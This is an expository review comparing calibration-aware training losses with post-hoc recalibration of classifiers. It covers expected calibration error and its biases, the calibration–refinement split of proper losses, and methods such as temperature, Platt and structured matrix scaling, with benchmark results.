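# Calibration-aware training losses versus post-hoc recalibration: what each gains and costs

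## Calibration, refinement and how they are measured

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scans into benign or malignant. Most modern classifiers also give each class a probability, and people who act on the output often need that probability as much as the class itself. For example, a hospital may want a doctor to look at every scan for which the model gives its prediction a probability below 95 per cent, and this rule only works if the probabilities are accurate. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and actual outcomes. Of the cases to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent turn out as predicted.

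Neural networks often fall short of this, and researchers have two main ways to correct it. Some change the training objective to make the network calibrated. Others train the network to tell the classes apart, then correct its probabilities with a small function fitted on held-out examples, which is called post-hoc recalibration. A smaller body of work includes the corrector in training. Comparisons of these approaches depend on how one measures calibration, and the most common measure has serious faults.

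### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.665, is its confidence.

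Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. When the same quantity is used to score predictions on test data, it is called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or log loss.

### Calibration of the top class and of the whole vector

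The weaker and more common definition of calibration looks only at the predicted class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, its predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. The stronger definition covers the full probability vector f(X) that the model produces for an input X. It requires that, among all inputs that receive the same vector, each class k occurs with exactly the frequency that the vector gives it:

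P(Y = k | f(X)) = f(X)ₖ for every class k.

A model can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Suppose it gives many inputs the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the three classes occur among them with frequencies of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The confidence of 0.6 is right, but the other two probabilities are each off by 0.2. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives a medical example in which a system assigns 50 per cent to a benign tumour, 10 per cent to an aggressive cancer and 40 per cent to a long list of other conditions. A patient has good reason to care whether the 10 per cent is accurate, even though the aggressive cancer is not the top prediction. The paper therefore also defines an intermediate notion, marginal calibration, which checks the probability of each class separately.

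### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of top-class calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

For example, a model might make 1,000 test predictions, 600 with confidence 0.9 and 400 with confidence 0.6. If 480 of the first group (80 per cent) and 240 of the second (60 per cent) are correct, then with one bin for each group, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06. On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by six percentage points.

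Real confidences take a continuous range of values, so the ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. Coarse bins hide errors when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. If 300 of the 400 less confident predictions in the example were correct instead, the model would be overconfident by 0.10 in one group and underconfident by 0.15 in the other. Two bins would give an ECE of 0.12, but a single bin covering all 1,000 predictions would give an ECE of zero, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78.

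Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this kind of cancellation can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also proved that for any fixed set of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49. They then tested an image classifier for the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, whose outputs they had already recalibrated. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (Their main measure squares the gaps before averaging, but they report similar findings for the ECE.) The problem is worse because confidences cluster in a few bins. According to *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019), most predictions of convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time, fall into only one or two of 15 bins.

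Fine bins bring the opposite problem. If a bin holds 20 predictions with confidence 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated model, its accuracy will be about seven percentage points too high or too low on average, by chance alone. Because the ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200 predictions, and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models, which are what calibration methods are meant to produce.

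This can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether choosing among three recalibration methods by each measure gave the same result as choosing by their best estimate of the true calibration error. The choices matched for three classifiers using the standard ECE, and for seven using a version that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) likewise found that rankings shift with the number of bins. The mean rank correlation between different bin counts was 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for bins that adapt to the data.

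The problem is worse in some settings than in others. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, found the same ranking of methods whether the ECE used 20, 30, 40 or 50 bins. The very large number of pixel-level predictions probably helps. Small differences in ECE on test sets of a few thousand examples are much less reliable.

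Newer estimators don't use bins. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a flexible correction to the model's outputs on one part of the data and measures how much the correction improves them on the rest. On average, this estimator can underestimate the true calibration error but not overestimate it, whereas binned ECE can do either. In tests on tasks where the true error was known, *V-ECE* was the most accurate of five estimators for problems with more than two classes.

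Whatever the estimator, a model can have almost no calibration error and still be useless. If half the photographs in a set show dogs and half show cats, a model that answers "50 per cent dog" to every one has confidence that matches its accuracy. The same holds for any constant forecast of the base rates, the overall frequencies of the classes. Meteorologists have long known the problem, since a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly reliable, as Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. On a finite test set, the ECE of such a forecast is slightly above zero because the sample's base rates differ a little from those used for the forecast. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, describes this constant forecast as the easiest way to recalibrate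 any classifier, and therefore reports the ECE only as a diagnostic and ranks methods by other scores.

### Proper losses and their two parts

Those other scores are proper losses. A loss is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes expected loss by reporting them. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. The two in general use are log loss, defined above, and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probability vector and the label vector, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

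The Brier score is proper for a yes-or-no event. If the event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum lies at p = q. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is lowest at p = 1 for any q above one half, so training on it would reward exaggerated forecasts. Log loss and the Brier score differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true class approaches zero, while the Brier score cannot exceed 2. Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as the main measure for *CalArena* for this reason.

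The expected value of any proper loss splits into two parts. Write C for the true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output f(X). If the model were perfectly calibrated, f(X) and C would be equal. Bröcker derived the split for every strictly proper loss with any finite number of classes, extending earlier results for the Brier score and for yes-or-no events. The derivation looks at one group of inputs with the same output at a time. Within a group the outcomes follow C, so the expected loss is the loss that C itself would incur as a forecast, plus an excess for having reported f(X) instead. Averaging over all groups gives

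expected loss = E[d(f(X), C)] + E[e(C)].

The excess d is a squared distance for the Brier score. For log loss, it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The average of d is the calibration error. The term e(C) measures how uncertain the outcome remains once the model's output is known, and for log loss it is the Shannon entropy. The average of e(C) is the refinement error, which is low when the outputs separate the classes well.

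The table illustrates this with the 1,000 predictions from the first ECE example. The event is "the prediction is correct", and the Brier score counts one squared error per prediction. The table compares the original model with a corrected version, which replaces 0.9 with 0.8, and with a constant forecast of 0.72, the overall share of correct predictions.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score (calibration + refinement) | Log loss (calibration + refinement) |
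|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 for 600 cases, 0.6 for 400 | 0.06 | 0.006 + 0.192 = 0.198 | 0.027 + 0.569 = 0.596 |
| Corrected: 0.8 for 600 cases, 0.6 for 400 | 0 | 0 + 0.192 = 0.192 | 0 + 0.569 = 0.569 |
| Constant: 0.72 for all cases | 0 | 0 + 0.202 = 0.202 | 0 + 0.593 = 0.593 |

The corrected model and the constant forecast have the same ECE, but the corrected model does better on both proper losses. The original model has a better Brier score than the constant forecast but a worse log loss, because the two losses penalise its overconfidence differently. Bröcker gave a general warning that poor calibration in one forecast can outweigh poor refinement in another, and that the ranking may depend on the loss. A single total loss is therefore weak evidence about networks trained with different objectives, since both calibration and refinement may have changed.

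Correcting the 0.9 to 0.8 removed all the calibration error and left the refinement error at 0.192, which no other correction could have lowered. Of the 600 predictions made with confidence 0.9, 480 are right and 120 are wrong, but all 600 have the same output. A function of the output alone can move the whole group to a new probability but cannot split it. It can also merge groups, as the constant forecast does, but this raises the refinement error from 0.192 to 0.202. Merging cannot lower the refinement error under any proper loss, because the uncertainty e is a concave function, so the uncertainty of a mixture is at least as high as the average uncertainty of its components.

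*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any number of classes, processing a model's outputs can never lower its refinement error, and leaves it unchanged if different outputs stay different. The paper also shows that refinement error equals the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration. The case for calibrating after training rests on this result. If a proper loss falls after recalibration, the improvement must therefore have come from better calibration.

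Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide refinement error into a part due to information the model discards and a part due to uncertainty that remains given the input. In their example, two kinds of input are equally common, the event has a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, and the model predicts 0.5 for both. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.25. Of this, 0.09 is unavoidable given the input, and 0.16 arises because the model does not tell the two kinds apart. Only a different model, not recalibration, can reduce the 0.16, so training remains the place to reduce refinement error, whatever one decides about calibration.

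### How overconfidence arises

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, so a network that minimised it over the whole population of inputs would be calibrated. But training minimises it over a finite set of examples, and large networks can usually classify all of them correctly. The true class then has the highest logit on every training example, so multiplying all logits by a number greater than one raises that class's probability and lowers the training loss without changing any predicted class. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the logits grow.

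Test examples behave differently because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose every example receives the logits 2, 1 and 0 in some order. On the training set, the class with logit 2 is always the true one. On the test set, it is the true one for 80 per cent of examples, and the class with logit 1 is the true one for the rest.

| All logits multiplied by | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
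|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 80% |

Training moves the network down the rows of this table. Larger logits help on the test set at first, when the model is underconfident. Later they do harm, because each mistake is penalised more heavily while accuracy stays the same. On the training data, a confidence of 0.99 is close to correct, since accuracy there is 100 per cent. Berta and colleagues describe overconfidence in deep networks as good calibration on the training set that does not carry over to new data. They add that refinement error on new data may still be falling while this happens.

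Guo and colleagues brought the phenomenon to wide attention in 2017. A 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems, but Guo's team found that newer, more accurate networks were not well calibrated. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer design, misclassified 45 per cent of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9 per cent. A 110-layer ResNet misclassified only 28 per cent but had an ECE of 16.5 per cent. The ECE was between 4 and 10 per cent on most of the image and text datasets they tested.

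Guo's team varied one design choice at a time and found that calibration worsened with greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation (which stabilises training by rescaling a network's internal signals) and less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have shown that these choices caused the change. Their most telling evidence came from a single network trained on CIFAR-100. After a cut in the learning rate at epoch 250, the test NLL began to rise again because the network's probabilities were getting worse, even though the test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 per cent. The team recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data.

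Separation is a powerful cause of overconfidence, but later work found that it is not the only one. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression, the simplest model trained with cross-entropy. On separable data, the model's weights grow without limit and its outputs approach 0 or 1, as in the account above. But the paper also proves, for normally distributed inputs and no penalty on the weights, that the model is overconfident even when examples far outnumber parameters and the data really do come from a logistic model. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so it shrinks as data accumulate. Overconfidence is not inevitable, since the paper also constructs a model that is slightly underconfident over a narrow range of probabilities.

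Calibration also depends on architecture. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image classifiers of the time, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference. Results on the ResNets of 2017 may therefore overstate how much calibration error there is to remove in newer models.

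Practitioners can remove calibration error during training or afterwards. A later correction can in principle eliminate calibration error, but it cannot reduce refinement error. A training loss designed for calibration affects both and can make either better or worse. A lower ECE straight after training therefore does not justify such a loss if a simple correction afterwards would have achieved the same. The loss has to give the network lower refinement error, outputs that are easier to correct, or probabilities that stay calibrated where a later correction fails.

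## Methods that recalibrate a trained model

To recalibrate a trained network f, the practitioner runs it on a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training and fits a function g to the results. The system then reports g(f(X)) instead of f(X). Calibration sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so g has to be fairly simple to avoid fitting chance patterns in the calibration set. If g is too rigid, however, it cannot describe the network's errors.

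The older methods recalibrate a single score for a yes-or-no event, such as "this scan shows a tumour" or, for a classifier with many classes, "the prediction is correct".

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by score and replaces every score in a bin with the share of the bin's examples in which the event occurred. For example, if the bin for scores from 0.9 to 1 holds 50 predictions and 41 of them are correct, every later score in that range becomes 0.82. This is the single value with the lowest squared error on those 50 examples, but it is an estimate with a standard error of about five percentage points.

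Binning also discards information. Suppose that, of the 50 predictions in the bin, 19 of the 25 with lower scores were correct and 22 of the 25 with higher scores were, and that this difference is real. The network had separated a group with 76 per cent accuracy from one with 88 per cent, and the bin merges them. Reporting 0.82 for every prediction gives a Brier score of 0.148, counting one squared error per prediction, compared with 0.144 for reporting 0.76 and 0.88 separately. Both forecasts are calibrated, so the whole difference is refinement error.

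Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, and it finds the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, works through the labels in order of score. For scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, it starts with each label as its own estimate. The third label is lower than the second, so the algorithm pools the two and gives both their average, 0.5. The estimates are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which never decrease, so no further pooling is needed.

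In this example, isotonic regression gives the scores 0.3 and 0.5 the same probability, which shows that it can merge cases the network had scored differently. It also gives the highest scores a probability of exactly 1, so the log loss is infinite if one later prediction with a score of 0.9 is wrong.

Two variants address these problems. Centred isotonic regression places each pooled value at the average score of its group and draws straight lines between these points. In the example, the value 0.5 is placed at a score of 0.4, so the line gives a score of 0.3 a probability of 0.33. Most merged scores now get different probabilities, but the method can still produce probabilities of 0 and 1.

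Venn–Abers prediction deals with those extremes. It adds the new case to the calibration set twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1, and runs isotonic regression each time. For a new case with a score of 0.95, the two runs give p₀ = 0.67 and p₁ = 1. The method combines them as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.75. Ordinary isotonic regression would have given 1, based on only two examples.

### Platt scaling and its relatives

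Platt scaling assumes a particular curve instead. It takes a score z, such as a network's logit for "yes", and computes

q = σ(az + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The parameters a and b are chosen to minimize log loss on the calibration set. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, the probability for a logit of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.69. As long as a is positive, higher scores still get higher probabilities, so different scores stay different and refinement error does not change. The predicted class can change, however, because b moves the logit at which the probability crosses one half. A logit of 0.3 gives "yes" a probability of 0.57 before this correction and 0.49 after it.

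Some software applies the Platt scaling formula to the probability instead of the logit, which gives a different family of curves. On 13 two-class image experiments in *CalArena*, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.034 with logits and 0.011 with probabilities. Published results for "Platt scaling" are therefore not always comparable.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, show when the Platt curve is the right one. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution within each class. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "yes" given a score equal the difference between two log densities, plus a constant. Each log density is a quadratic function of z, and in the difference the coefficient of z² is

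1/(2s₀²) − 1/(2s₁²),

where s₀² and s₁² are the variances of the scores in the two classes. If the variances are equal, this term vanishes and leaves az + b. If they differ, the correct curve needs a squared term. Quadratic scaling adds one, at the cost of a third number to fit. Because a parabola turns round, it can also give two different scores the same probability.

Beta calibration fits three numbers, a, b and c. It replaces Platt scaling's az + b with a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c, where p is the original probability, so it can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. Setting a = b turns it back into Platt scaling.

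### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling applies to any number of classes and fits only one number, the temperature T. It divides every logit by T before the softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

For logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the original probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it. Since the temperature is positive, the order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class and accuracy don't change either. Outputs that differ before scaling also still differ afterwards.

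The fitted temperature is the one with the lowest NLL on the calibration set. Guo and colleagues show that at this temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit weighted by the model's probabilities. In the previous section's example of an overconfident network, the logits were 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the class with the highest logit was the true one 80 per cent of the time, with the runner-up true otherwise. The true class's average logit is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and the weighted average also equals 9 at a temperature of 2.9. Dividing the logits by 2.9 lowers the confidence from 0.99 to 0.83 and the NLL from 1.01 to 0.54.

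Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, worked very well in the 2017 experiments. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent and the NLL from 1.50 to 1.04, while the error rate stayed at 27.8 per cent. When Guo's team fitted a separate scale for each class, the scales came out nearly equal, so the team described miscalibration as "intrinsically low dimensional".

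Temperature scaling can fail when the temperature is fitted. If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the loss is lowest at a temperature of zero, where every confidence is 1. Berta's team prevents this by smoothing the labels slightly. The team also found that the original public code sometimes failed to converge. Across 1,365 experiments, that code raised the log loss by 0.028 on average, while the team's own version lowered it by 0.015. The original developers have since fixed the fault.

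### Extending two-class methods to many classes

Binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling must be adapted to correct a vector of probabilities. The usual adaptation, one-versus-rest, fits a separate corrector for each class, treating that class as "yes" and all others as "no", then divides the corrected values by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Because each corrector adjusts its own class separately, the ranking of the classes can change. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the correctors change these to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.44, 0.50 and 0.06, so the second class now ranks first. Such changes sometimes improve accuracy, but with many classes they can greatly reduce it. When Guo's team applied histogram binning to an ImageNet classifier, its ECE fell from 6.3 to 4.5 per cent, but its error rate rose from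 22.6 to 48.3 per cent. Isotonic regression raised the error rate only to 23.2 per cent. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) cites a stricter version of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy.

Part of the problem is that each corrector has few positive examples. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that with 25,000 calibration images and 1,000 equally common classes, each corrector gets only 25 images of its own class. The paper's alternative, Top-versus-All, fits a single corrector to estimate whether the prediction is correct. If the classifier is 80 per cent accurate, the same images supply 20,000 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones. Top-versus-All adjusts the confidence after the network has chosen its class, so accuracy cannot change.

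For ResNets on ImageNet, switching histogram binning from one-versus-rest to Top-versus-All cut the average ECE from 7.5 per cent to 0.55 per cent, compared with 2.65 per cent for ordinary temperature scaling. Based on these results, the paper recommends binning as the best method overall. But Top-versus-All corrects only the confidence and discards the other probabilities. The binned confidence also takes only a few values, and the paper advises temperature scaling or isotonic regression for ranking predictions from most to least certain.

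### Vector, matrix and structured matrix scaling

Other methods extend temperature scaling with more parameters. Vector scaling gives each class its own scale and shift. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a shift, so it can correct, for example, a network that gives too much probability to "wolf" whenever "dog" also scores highly. The number of parameters in matrix scaling grows roughly with the square of the number of classes.

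| Method | Numbers to fit, 10 classes | Numbers to fit, 1,000 classes | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | 20 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Matrix scaling | 110 | 1,001,000 | Yes |
| Structured matrix scaling | 110, with penalties | 1,001,000, with penalties | Yes |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 5,000 calibration images. For the 110-layer ResNet, matrix scaling raised the ECE from 16.5 to 25.5 per cent and the error rate from 27.8 to 38.8 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence for simple correction methods.

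Structured matrix scaling first applies temperature scaling, then fits a full matrix that starts as the identity, which leaves the logits unchanged. Separate penalties discourage changes to the class scales, the links between classes and the shifts. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The method therefore stays close to temperature scaling when data is scarce and can learn a more detailed correction when there is more. The initial temperature step matters because the same penalty would otherwise act differently on networks with large and small logits.

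In the 1,365 experiments mentioned above, all on tabular data, structured matrix scaling lowered the log loss by an average of 0.021, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling. Dirichlet calibration, an earlier attempt to penalise the matrix, lowered it by 0.009, while matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 0.064.

On image classifiers, the benefit of the extra parameters depends on the network. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.602 and structured matrix scaling by 0.608, so the extra parameters added almost nothing. For the small, old LeNet, the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273. LeNet was not badly overconfident before recalibration, and a single temperature could not fix most of the errors in its probabilities.

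### A large comparison of recalibration methods

Most earlier comparisons covered a handful of networks and ranked methods by ECE. Berta and colleagues built *CalArena* to compare dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one trained model with one dataset. About 1,750 of these use tabular data and 41 use images. Every method receives the same probabilities from frozen models. Methods that need logits use log probabilities instead, which made no measurable difference to temperature scaling where the team could check.

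The main measure is the Brier score before recalibration minus the Brier score after it. This difference rises with better calibration and falls if a method merges cases or changes predictions for the worse. The main rankings use the share of competing methods that each method beats, averaged over experiments.

Smooth curves with a logistic form did best. For two-class problems, the best methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration. For problems with more classes, structured matrix scaling came first, followed by its vector version and ordinary vector scaling. Fitting a spline, a smooth but more flexible curve with a penalty on bending, came fourth in both groups. The authors conclude that suitable penalties matter more than the number of parameters. General-purpose learners such as boosted decision trees mostly did worse than dedicated methods, although restricting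 them to small trees and non-decreasing curves helped.

The table shows average results for some of these methods on the 20 image experiments with more than two classes, excluding ImageNet. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Method | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in ECE (percentage points) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 8.9 | +0.8 |
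| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 8.5 | +0.6 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 0.042 | 7.3 | +0.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width bins | 0.003 | 5.1 | −0.6 |
| Histogram binning, equal-count bins | −0.051 | 6.7 | −10.9 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | −0.101 | −4.2 | −4.4 |

Equal-count binning looks successful here by ECE alone, but it reduced accuracy by almost 11 points. Across 832 two-class tabular experiments, it also had the best ECE of all 20 entries but the worst Brier score. Quadratic scaling had the best Brier score but ranked only thirteenth on ECE. Binning methods match confidence to accuracy within groups, as ECE requires, and ECE does not penalize them for erasing distinctions between predictions.

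The most extreme case is ImageNet, where equal-count binning lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points but still improved the ECE by almost three. *CalArena* uses ten bins per class, so the top bin for "goldfish" holds a tenth of all calibration images, but only about one image in 1,000 shows a goldfish. Even if the top bin contains every goldfish, its corrected probability is about 0.01. Each image lands in the top bin of many classes, and all of them get about the same small value. These values barely distinguish the classes, so accuracy falls, but the ECE improves because the model's low confidence roughly matches its low accuracy.

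This also resolves most of the conflict with the 2024 recommendation to use binning. That recommendation concerned ECE and a single corrector for the confidence, whereas *CalArena* scores the whole probability vector and fits one binning corrector per class. Fitting the bins to whether the prediction is correct avoids the severe failure on ImageNet, but it still merges different confidences.

Smoother recalibration methods tend to do better, but there are exceptions. On the two-class image experiments, Venn–Abers prediction had the largest average improvement in Brier score, and ordinary isotonic regression did better than its smoother, centred version. Methods designed for many classes also need enough classes to be worth using. On tabular datasets with only three classes, the one-versus-rest spline beat structured matrix scaling more often than not. On ImageNet, where full matrices were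 too slow to fit, an ensemble version of temperature scaling did best. It averages the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and a uniform distribution.

How much recalibration helps depends mostly on the model. On the 20 image experiments in the table, uncorrected networks beat fewer than a fifth of the competing methods. On the 832 two-class tabular experiments, uncorrected models beat about half, and the best method improved the Brier score by an average of 0.004, with a 95 per cent interval that includes zero.

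### When recalibration makes tabular models worse

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, trained 21 kinds of classifier on two-class tabular tasks and applied five recalibration methods to each, using a separate part of the training data for calibration. Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by 14.2 per cent on average, beta calibration by 13.7 per cent and Platt scaling by 9.8 per cent. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7 per cent but raised log loss slightly, as one would expect from a method that sometimes assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The fifth method, Pearsonify, made both scores worse.

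Recalibration often did harm, which the averages do not show. Beta calibration improved log loss in 67 per cent of cases. Venn–Abers prediction improved it in 63 per cent, but had fewer extreme failures. Platt scaling improved it in 49.8 per cent, so its large average gain must come from big improvements to some poorly calibrated models.

Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a classical linear method, but usually worsened the log loss of CatBoost, a popular system of boosted decision trees. TabICL, a pretrained network for tables, and the Explainable Boosting Machine also ranked higher without recalibration. These were three of the four best uncorrected models by log loss. The fourth, a pretrained network called TabPFN, benefited from beta calibration. A model whose probabilities are already close to correct has little to gain, and errors in fitting the corrector can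 outweigh that gain.

Some of the damage may come from weaker training rather than from the corrector, as the authors acknowledge, because setting aside calibration data left the recalibrated models with fewer examples to learn from. *CalArena* avoids this problem by comparing each frozen model with itself before and after recalibration. Across 314 experiments with strong tabular models, its best methods improved the Brier score by 0.0025 on average, again with an interval that includes zero. Together, the two studies suggest that recalibrating a strong tabular model is worth trying, but that practitioners should keep the correction only if it improves a proper loss on separate data.

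### What a single temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling moves all confidences in the same direction. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs, predicts each equally often, and always has a confidence of 0.8. Its "cat" predictions are right 90 per cent of the time and its "dog" predictions 70 per cent. Overall accuracy is 80 per cent, so the ECE is zero and the best temperature is 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet every probability is off by 0.1. Platt scaling can correct this completely, because its shift b moves probability from one class to the other.

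Temperature scaling also cannot fully correct the overconfident three-class network from earlier. At the best temperature, the network gives the three classes probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03, but their true frequencies are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. Its log loss is 0.54, and a perfect correction would reach 0.50. Berta and colleagues show, by analysing normal distributions, that such cases are not unusual. With several classes, the correct adjustment is in general a quadratic function of the logits, and it reduces to matrix scaling only if every class has the same spread and correlations. They did not pursue the full quadratic version because it would need more than a million parameters for 100 classes.

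Recalibration is also limited by the labels, because most datasets record only one per example, often the majority vote of several people. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on every image in some group, and the network always picks the majority's class. Its accuracy against the majority labels is 100 per cent, so recalibration pushes its confidence on these images towards 1. But a user who wants to know how likely a person is to agree with the network needs a confidence of 0.7.

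In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured this effect on two datasets that keep the individual judgements. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements per sentence pair of whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the human label distributions, then compared their Brier scores against those distributions on separate examples.

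Temperatures fitted to single labels did worse than those fitted to human distributions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gap was only 0.002 to 0.003 for images but averaged 0.079 for sentence pairs, where the temperature fitted to human distributions was about two to three and a half times as high as the one fitted to single labels. The pattern was the same with isotonic regression, so the problem lies in the labels used for fitting, not in temperature scaling itself.

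The size of the language gap needs careful interpretation because the second temperature had an advantage. Dogah chose it to minimise the same Brier score on data from the same source as the test examples. The first temperature came from an ordinary validation set, whereas ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous sentences. This mismatch seems to matter a great deal on one half of ChaosNLI, where the temperature fitted to single labels left the smallest model with an ECE of 24 per cent even when majority votes served as the true labels, compared with 4 per cent for the other temperature. Some of the gap therefore reflects harder test examples rather than human disagreement itself.

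A more flexible recalibration method does not help if it is fitted to the wrong labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tested a method that chooses a separate temperature for each input. A ResNet-50 recalibrated this way had an ECE of 4.4 per cent when measured against labels drawn at random from the human annotators of CIFAR-10H, slightly worse than the 4.3 per cent from a single temperature. The study also found that individual annotators' labels are as useful for fitting a temperature as the full distribution of labels for each image. An ordinary temperature fitted to individual labels can therefore give probabilities that reflect human disagreement, provided the dataset includes those labels and not just the majority vote.

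## The case for calibrating only after training

Recalibration can remove a finished network's calibration error without raising its refinement error, but it cannot reduce the refinement error, which is the lowest loss that any relabelling of the model's outputs can reach. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues therefore argue that training should minimize refinement error alone and leave calibration error to be corrected afterwards, a rule they call "refine, then calibrate". The two errors reach their minima at different times during training, so a network chosen for its total loss is a compromise between them.

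### Refinement error as the loss after the best relabelling

The theorem behind the argument holds for any proper loss and any number of classes. Write Risk(f) for the expected loss of a model f on new data, and let g range over all functions that turn one probability vector into another (with a technical condition that rules out pathological cases). Then

refinement error of f = min over g of Risk(g ∘ f)

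calibration error of f = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g ∘ f).

A relabelling has to give the same new vector to all inputs that share an output. Because the loss is proper, the best choice is the true class frequencies among those inputs. Doing this for every output removes all the calibration error and leaves only the refinement error.

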